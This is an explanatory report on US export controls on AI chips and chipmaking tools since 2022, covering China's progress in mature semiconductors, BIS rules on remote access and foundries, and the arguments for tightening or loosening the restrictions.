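# US restrictions on AI chips, China's progress in mature semiconductors, and the risk of war over Taiwan

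## Chips, process nodes and how computing power is measured

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most capable processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, drew up the restrictions and has revised them many times. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them on military grounds, citing China's use of advanced computers in military planning, signals intelligence and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

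China had set out to build its own chip industry well before that. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the national plan to 2014 and gives its goal as world leadership in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Chinese factories now make a large share of the world's older, simpler chips but remain well behind in making the newest ones. Most of the newest chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own and has not ruled out taking by force. Some critics of the restrictions argue that cutting China off from Taiwan's chips gives it less to lose by attacking. Judging that argument requires knowing what different chips do and who makes them.

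### Process nodes

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. A foundry is a company that makes chips that other firms design. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, and the largest in China is SMIC.

A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and a smaller number means denser transistors. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor but is now closer to a product name, so density is a better way to compare nodes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, puts TSMC's N3P process, a 3-nanometre node, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's densest process in mass production,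 N+3, has 113 million. The leading edge, meaning the densest processes in mass production anywhere, was at about 3 and 2 nanometres in 2026.

Transistor density matters a great deal for an AI accelerator, a processor that trains or runs AI models. Nearly all of the work in such a model is multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of small arithmetic units can do in parallel, and adding units makes the chip faster. A single die can only be about 850 square millimetres, roughly the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so fitting more units on it requires smaller transistors. Smaller transistors also use less electricity per operation, and electricity is a large part of a data centre's costs.

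A chip that controls power in a car does little arithmetic. It switches currents on and off, often at voltages that would destroy a tiny transistor, and the parts that carry those currents have to be large. A finer process would raise the price without improving anything the driver could notice. *Thin Ice*, a 2024 study of China's older chips by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that engineers call 28 nanometres the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for many cars and industrial machines. Some power components are still made on 350-nanometre lines.

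Chips like these, at 28 nanometres or larger, are called mature, legacy or foundational chips. They run household appliances, power supplies, medical devices, farm equipment and aircraft. A smartphone contains a leading-edge processor and many mature chips. Mature chips are cheap and sell in enormous numbers. They made up 88% of world chip sales by volume in 2023 and 40% by value, according to a summary of an August 2026 Congressional Research Service report by Legis1, a legislative news service. During the pandemic, the lack of a single mature chip could stop a car assembly line.

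Most weapons run on mature chips too. When the Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on its first rule, one commenter pointed out that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which the controls would barely affect. The Bureau conceded that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but answered that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers engineers use to design other advanced weapons. So the military case for the controls rests on a few weapons that need advanced chips and on the supercomputers used to design weapons, much more than on ordinary missiles or radars.

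### Where mature ends and advanced begins

US law sets different size thresholds for chip subsidies and export controls. In 2023 the Commerce Department attached conditions to subsidies under the CHIPS Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. Those conditions defined legacy chips as those at 28 nanometres or larger. The export controls of October 2022 treat logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data) as advanced at 16/14 nanometres or smaller. The threshold has two numbers because rival manufacturers sold much the same generation of chips under both.

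According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), under the wording BIS adopted in December 2024, a logic chip also meets the export definition of advanced if its transistors are non-planar. A planar transistor lies flat in the silicon. In the common non-planar kind, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface like a fin, and the electrode that switches it wraps around three sides, which reduces leakage. Memory chips have separate tests. NAND flash, the storage in phones and laptops, counts as advanced if it has 128 layers or more.

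The 22- and 20-nanometre processes fall between the two lines, so a flat-transistor chip at those nodes is neither legacy nor advanced. A 22-nanometre chip with fins, such as Intel began selling in 2012, falls under the export definition despite its node. Little of the world's output is in this gap, but sources treat it differently. The summary by Legis1 starts the mature category at "22nm to 28nm", while Rhodium Group groups some of its capacity figures into a band from 20 to 40 nanometres. Two figures for the share of "mature" production may therefore not cover quite the same chips.

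### The parts of an AI chip and who makes them

People use "chip" to mean either a single die or the finished package that a data centre buys. An AI chip in the second sense contains several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it, holding the model's data and feeding it to the logic die. HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked to fit a lot of capacity into a small space, which is difficult to manufacture. The logic die and HBM both sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, whose thousands of short connections carry far more data than the wires on a circuit board could. Assembling these parts is called packaging. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell, which has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

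No single company or country makes a complete AI chip. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips but owns no chip factory. TSMC fabricates the logic dies and does much of the packaging. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the memory, and the American firm Micron is the third supplier. TSMC buys its lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. American, Japanese and Dutch firms make most of the other tools a chip factory needs, for etching, deposition and inspection.

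Lithography machines print a chip's circuit by shining light through a patterned plate onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The shorter the light's wavelength, the finer the pattern it can print. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. A factory with only DUV machines can still print finer details than one exposure allows by using multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, so that the lines of one fall between the lines of another. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, so the factory makes fewer wafers, each wafer costs more, and more of them are spoiled. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class chips this way. Epoch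 AI expects that without EUV, SMIC will not get past the density of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

Spoiled chips weigh especially heavily on AI. The yield of a process is the share of the dies on a wafer that work. If defects land on the wafer at random, the chance that a die escapes all of them shrinks exponentially as the die gets bigger:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through a case. Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone chip, measures 137 square millimetres. Suppose that 70% of them work, which implies about one defect for every 380 square millimetres of silicon. On the same production line only 12% of dies the size of a large AI chip, 800 square millimetres, would work. A foundry can thus turn out respectable phone chips on a process that would ruin it in AI accelerators. (Real designs soften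 the loss somewhat, by including spare units and switching off the broken ones.)

### Counting computing power

An export rule needs a number that separates a controlled chip from a free one. In October 2022 BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it worked on, but left "operation" undefined, and exporters complained that they could not do the sum. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that measure with total processing performance, or TPP, and objective criteria for calculating it. In its simplest form:

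TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply, and AI models tolerate a good deal of imprecision. An Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 runs at half the speed, 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 again gives about 15,800. The formula includes the bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change the score just by quoting the chip's speed in longer or shorter numbers. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

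The basic export control on a single chip begins at a TPP of 4,800, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

Because TPP adds up across chips, BIS can use it to cap whole data centres. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 covers remote access, the renting of computing power in a data centre abroad. A data centre may provide up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies before its chips need a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 TPP each, roughly 760 H100s would reach that ceiling. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of about 750. Newer chips reach the ceiling in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B300 performs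 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so about 220 would be enough.

Researchers who compare countries or companies tend to prefer the H100-equivalent, which expresses any amount of computing power as a number of H100s. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's 1,979 trillion per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion per second, so it counts as about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no suitable native 8-bit format, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed instead.

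Both measures describe what a chip could do if its arithmetic units were never idle. In practice they are often idle, partly because they have to wait for data from memory. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can generate text. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster and larger memory, which makes it better for this work. Huawei's 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic performance but roughly the same memory bandwidth. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing policy for some chips in January 2026, it set a limit on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP.

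Networking also affects how much useful work chips can do, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours but only 100 to chips outside the rack. Software can matter even more. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip under one program for running models and 9,228 under another. Counting H100-equivalents is therefore a fair way to measure how much silicon a country has, but a rougher way to measure how much useful work its companies get from it. The count probably overstates what Chinese chips can do in practice, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

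### Why both countries depend on Taiwan

TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but most of its leading-edge capacity is still in Taiwan, and no other foundry could fill Nvidia's orders at close to the same volume. If Taiwan's factories stopped, American AI companies would lose most of their supply of new chips. China also depends on Taiwan, though less visibly. Its chip designers can still use Taiwanese foundries for products that fall outside the controls, and the Congressional Research Service lists this access among the gaps in the US rules. Even Huawei, which US rules have barred from TSMC since 2020, has relied on it. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, and expects the last of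 that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei would then have to get its logic dies mainly from SMIC.

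## What the United States has restricted since 2022

Under US export controls, a company that wants to send a controlled item to China applies to BIS for a licence. BIS judges the application under a published policy. It nearly always refuses applications subject to a "presumption of denial", but may well approve those subject to "case-by-case review". Some of the largest changes since 2022 altered only this policy, not the list of controlled items, so a chip can be controlled and still go to China legally.

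BIS restricts exports in three ways. It controls AI chips based on their performance, and chipmaking tools based on what they can do and what the receiving factory makes. It also requires a licence to export almost anything to the foreign organisations on its Entity List.

### How American law reaches goods made abroad

BIS's authority covers American goods anywhere in the world and foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, normally 25% (the *de minimis* level). A law that covered only shipments from American ports would do little, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan and many of the best chipmaking tools come from the Netherlands and Japan.

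The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods with no American parts. An item made abroad falls under US law if it is going to a destination or buyer the rule covers and was made either with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is a product of American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so almost all advanced chips meet the production condition. An H100 that goes from TSMC to a server assembler in Asia and then to Shenzhen needs an American licence even though it never enters the United States.

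Washington applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, and it can reach foreign companies that ship foreign-made goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the German engineering group Bosch sent Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software between 2020 and 2024, and agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty. The sensors were a type common in phones and cars.

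BIS applies the same reasoning to chips that Huawei designs itself. In May 2025, it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The chips were made with American technology, so BIS believes they may have needed a licence before Huawei received them.

### AI chips

The controls of October 2022 applied to a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on BIS's measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 and had a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's arithmetic performance and less than half its link speed. The slower links made it harder to train large models, but Chinese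 companies were still getting nearly the best processors in the world.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which ended sales of both models. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's dies in square millimetres

Without the density limits, a supplier could have sold several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, to do the work of one large one. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more now needs a licence if its density reaches 5.92. A lighter tier, which at first let exporters ship after notifying BIS, begins at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600, and at 1.6 for those with a TPP of 2,400. To fall below every threshold, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 500 square millimetres of silicon, which makes its computing power expensive.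 Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards this area. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), BIS intended the changes to close loopholes in the first year's rules.

Nvidia again designed a chip to stay just within the new limits. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under 2,400, on a die of 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, which makes it a poor chip for training models. But the 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so it runs models well.

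| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
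| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. It did this for Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia told investors on April 15, 2025 that the government now required a licence for the chip and had cited the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August, with the published thresholds still unchanged, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales.

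On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule's two examples are the H200, which qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X, which qualifies narrowly with a TPP of about 20,900. The B30A, a single-die version of Blackwell that Nvidia was developing for China in 2025, would not qualify because its TPP would be about 27,000, half that of the B300.

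An applicant has to meet a string of conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States, or one chip for China for every two at home.
- The sales may not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States and with no stake in the deal, must test a sample from each shipment on American soil.
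- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through America on their way to China. This also lets the US government use an import tariff to collect the 25% share of sales that Trump had announced. Shipments directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centre outside China, such as in Malaysia. As a result, a Chinese company can get an H200 more easily inside China than abroad.

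The stated aim also shifted. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said its rules restricted China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage. In January 2026 the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

### Chipmaking tools

The same machine can often make both old and new chips. An immersion lithography machine, the best kind of DUV tool, can print 28-nanometre circuits and, with multipatterning, 7-nanometre ones. BIS therefore applies two tests. Tools on its list of advanced equipment need a licence for any factory in China, whatever the factory makes. Any other item that falls under US law, even a replacement valve, needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a site that makes advanced chips, as the export rules define them. Since October 2022, American citizens, residents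 and companies have also needed a licence to help such a site make advanced chips, even if they supply nothing American.

Most tools for mature nodes remain legal to sell to China. A Chinese factory that makes 40-nanometre chips and is not on the Entity List can buy older lithography machines and a wide range of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment without a licence. BIS left this trade open on purpose because its target was advanced chips. But the factory test depends on the exporter knowing what the factory makes, and the factory can later move a machine bought for 28-nanometre chips to a more advanced line.

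The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the tool controls in October 2023. A much larger package in December 2024 added controls on 24 more types of tool and three types of software. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the package's aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The second aim is much broader than keeping particular chips from the Chinese military.

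The same package controlled HBM for the first time. It applies to stacks with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every HBM product then on the market. Two of the three main suppliers are South Korean, so the control relies on the foreign direct product rule. The control covers stacks shipped separately, which Huawei or another designer could place beside its own processor. Memory already inside a finished AI chip falls under the rules for that chip.

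The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers foreign-made tools going to China, and the other covers goods going to a designated group of companies on the Entity List. Under the first, a tool can fall under US law merely because it contains a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern tool does.

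A handful of foreign companies could import American tools for their factories in China under a standing authorisation, without applying for a licence each time. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end this authorisation. It said it would license what the existing factories needed to keep running but did not intend to license expansion or better technology.

### Where the Dutch and Japanese rules differ

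Japan and the Netherlands control much of the same advanced equipment as the United States, but neither copied the American system. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool since July 2023. Its rule applies to most of the world without naming China, and exempts 42 friendly destinations from the stricter procedure. In September 2023, the Netherlands began controlling exports of ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. It was already refusing to license EUV machines for China.

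The Dutch rule did not at first cover ASML's slightly older NXT:1970i and 1980i machines, which can still make 7-nanometre chips by multipatterning. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of these machines to advanced Chinese factories because they contain some American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for both models, so ASML now applies to The Hague. The Netherlands added several kinds of measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

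In return for similar controls, the December 2024 US package exempted tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries from the new foreign direct product rule for tools. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia did not get the exemption.

The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 were narrower than the American ones in how they treated factories and people. They applied to listed equipment, while the American rules can also restrict an ordinary spare part because of the factory it is going to. Neither country stopped its own engineers from working at advanced Chinese plants. American toolmakers had to withdraw their staff from those plants in October 2022, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue to service many of their machines there. The three countries' rules are much more alike for mature factories, because all of them leave most of the equipment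 free to sell.

### Named companies

A company on the Entity List needs a licence to receive American goods, even goods that are not advanced, so this restriction affects mature chips more often than the others do. Washington listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. Licence terms vary. For SMIC, BIS applied a presumption of denial to items needed uniquely for nodes of 10 nanometres or smaller and reviewed other items case by case, so suppliers could still seek licences to equip its older lines. The December 2024 package added 140 organisations to the list, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

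Restrictions on listed companies also cover sales that pass through another country. In 2021 and 2022 the American toolmaker Applied Materials sent ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a listed Chinese company. The goods were worth about $126 million. In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum.

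For most of this period, the Entity List covered only the companies it named, so an unlisted subsidiary could buy what its listed parent could not. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Within weeks, during a trade truce with Beijing, it suspended the change until November 9, 2026 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

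### Data centres in other countries

Controls on shipments to China did not address customers' remote use of chips located in other countries. The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy without limit, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that each country in the middle group had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could double by making security commitments to Washington. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) of the most advanced closed models.

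Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Older controls stayed in place, but the announcement left doubt about which ones. As late as May 31, 2026, BIS had to confirm in guidance that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026).

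Renting computing power from data centres outside China, meanwhile, seemed legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips as companies there built data centres, many of them to sell computing power to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips with an interim final rule, which it released on November 16, 2026 and put into force three days later. The aim, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on these chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre abroad that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million in total processing performance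 (TPP) to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold is equivalent to a few hundred chips, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies could ship more than twice the new threshold without a licence as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

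Splitting the work between sites that operate as one system does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds their capacity together. The limit also applies to work done through an intermediary, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not give its supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of any prohibited use. An operator whose chips are already installed needs permission before it starts providing access above the limit, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign data centres.

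According to the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), the restriction applies only to data centres outside the United States, so it does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. The firm also finds the text unclear on whether the 12 million applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. For an operator with dozens of Chinese customers, a per-customer limit would allow dozens of times as much in total.

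The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, if someone files a report with BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a definition that requires such a system to be designed and used exclusively for this work, so a cluster that ranks videos but also trains a chatbot would not qualify.

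Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the customer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports its sales monthly. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only preapproved organisations can receive the chips without a licence. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

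### Chips that Chinese companies order from foundries

The November rule also narrowed Chinese designers' access to foundries in Taiwan and elsewhere. Huawei had obtained AI dies from TSMC through another company, and in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to prevent a repeat. Foundries had to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below was a controlled AI chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attested that the finished chip had few enough transistors, generally fewer than 30 billion.

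That second route is now largely closed to Chinese designers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a designer based in China, or with a Chinese parent, must generally hold approved or authorised status itself. Authorised status is open only to designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries, so a Chinese company would have to get individual approval from BIS. This makes it hard for Chinese designers to legally order even a modest 7-nanometre phone processor from TSMC. The presumption does not cover chips at 28 nanometres and larger, and a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can still have them made in Taiwan.

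### The February 2027 deadline

Data centres that were already providing Chinese customers with more than the limit have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that BIS guidance issued on December 1 set the deadline at February 17, 2027 and promised case-by-case review. AnJie Broad warns its clients that operators must have the licence by then, and that a pending application is not enough.

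BIS's legal authority over remote access to chips is uncertain. Its earlier guidance said that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now argues that part of this trade was illegal all along, because the 2023 wording already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. An operator that tested them by continuing without a licence would risk its future chip supply, because BIS has threatened export restrictions against data centres that do so.

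## The main positions on the restrictions

In 2026 Washington both loosened and tightened the restrictions. In January it opened a legal route into China for Nvidia's H200 chip, and in November it limited Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. People who welcome one of these changes usually dislike the other. They disagree largely about facts, particularly what China can make for itself and how it reacts when Washington blocks sales. Four positions cover most of the argument in the United States, and Beijing gives its own account.

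### Tighten the restrictions

Those who want tighter restrictions believe that computing power will decide who leads in AI and that China cannot produce enough of it. They conclude that Washington should close every remaining route by which China gets chips or chipmaking tools.

In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) argues that all the other controls depend on the controls on chipmaking tools, because a ban on selling AI chips to China works only until Chinese factories can make equivalents. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The argument rests on the premise that AI and modern weapons need advanced chips, which nobody can make without tools from the US and its allies. China learned to make solar panels and batteries and came to dominate both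 markets, but chipmaking tools are much harder to copy because they combine decades of work in optics, plasma physics and materials.

McGuire argues that controls work when they cover all of China. The Netherlands has refused to send EUV machines anywhere in China since 2019, and McGuire credits this with keeping Chinese factories from making 5-nanometre chips. Controls on particular factories have had gaps, because companies can move machines between plants and allied engineers still service equipment at SMIC.

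McGuire's main proposal is a countrywide ban on exporting to China any tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the only size that advanced factories use. Most plants that make chips at 90 nanometres or below also use this size, so the ban would slow China's growth in mature chips too. McGuire counts that as a benefit, because if China dominated mature chips, it could threaten to cut off foreign manufacturers. The plan would also suspend allies' exemption from the foreign direct product rule until their controls matched the American ones.

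How strict the restrictions should be depends on how large a lead Washington wants. For years it aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". By that standard any Chinese progress is a loss, even if American companies are progressing faster, and it is hard to say when the controls would be tight enough.

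One objection to tightening the restrictions is that American sales would take business from Huawei and so slow it down. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) replies that Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, so Huawei can sell everything it makes even if Nvidia is in the market. (Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.) An imported H200 therefore adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei customers by telling companies what to buy. The think tank adds that a buyer can match a cluster of newer chips by buying more H200s, at a higher total cost, so holding back the newest generation protects the American lead less than it seems to. The reply about Huawei's sales depends on the shortage, because American sales would start to displace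 Chinese ones if Huawei could fill all its orders.

That distinction underlies the SCALE Act, one of six bills that the House Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to pass. It would tie the limit on American AI chip exports to what China can already make at scale. Another, the MATCH Act, would restrict the most important tools across all of China, with Washington acting alone if its allies refused to follow. The committee also asked for licence requirements on remote access and an end to the exceptions that let Chinese designers order advanced chips from foreign foundries. BIS's November rule has since partly met both requests.

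A third bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, has come closest to passing. According to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren got it into the final negotiations over this year's defence bill. The act would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to China for at least 18 months.

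Tightening the restrictions has support in both parties. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, proposes banning sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia of putting profit before national security.

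### The restrictions defeat themselves

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue the opposite in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They accept that the controls have held back China's most advanced chips, but are concerned about the controls' effect on Chinese customers.

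Beijing has wanted its own chip industry for decades and has put enormous sums into one since 2014. That money could build factories but couldn't make Chinese companies want the products. Phone makers preferred the better foreign chips, and chip factories preferred the better foreign tools, since an unreliable machine can ruin many wafers. Then Washington began cutting companies off from foreign suppliers. Relying on a supplier that the next rule might block became a risk, and a worse Chinese product could be the safer purchase. The resulting orders gave Chinese suppliers revenue and, just as usefully, customers who planned around their future products. In the CSIS account, the controls thus created the demand that Beijing's subsidies had failed to create, and the evidence cited is Chinese toolmakers' growing share of their home market.

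They accept that the controls have hindered China, whose factories have struggled to get beyond 7 nanometres, and that the shortage of advanced chips slowed large AI projects and military simulations. They expect the US advantage to be temporary, and they suspect that Washington did not foresee how fast China would respond, particularly in mature chips and tools.

They partly acknowledge a difficulty with their account. Over the same years, the Chinese government was also ordering companies to buy Chinese products, and those products were improving. Chinese suppliers would therefore have won some customers even without the US restrictions.

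Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) had argued earlier, in *Whack-a-Chip*, that the restrictions were futile because Chinese AI companies could still get restricted chips by stockpiling, smuggling or renting them, and could use good software to get more from the chips they were allowed to buy. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said that it had trained the model on H20s, which could still be sold freely to China. The published code showed that Tencent had got more from its chips by using shorter numbers for much of the arithmetic, spreading the model efficiently across many chips, and using only part of the model to process each word. The researchers also showed that such code can reveal the hardware behind a model, since Tencent's used functions found only on Nvidia's data-centre chips from the A100's generation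 onwards.

The example proves less than they claimed. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but it has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which is usually what limits training. Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to do the work of one H100. The controls made the model more expensive but did not stop it. American laboratories can also use the same software techniques on more chips.

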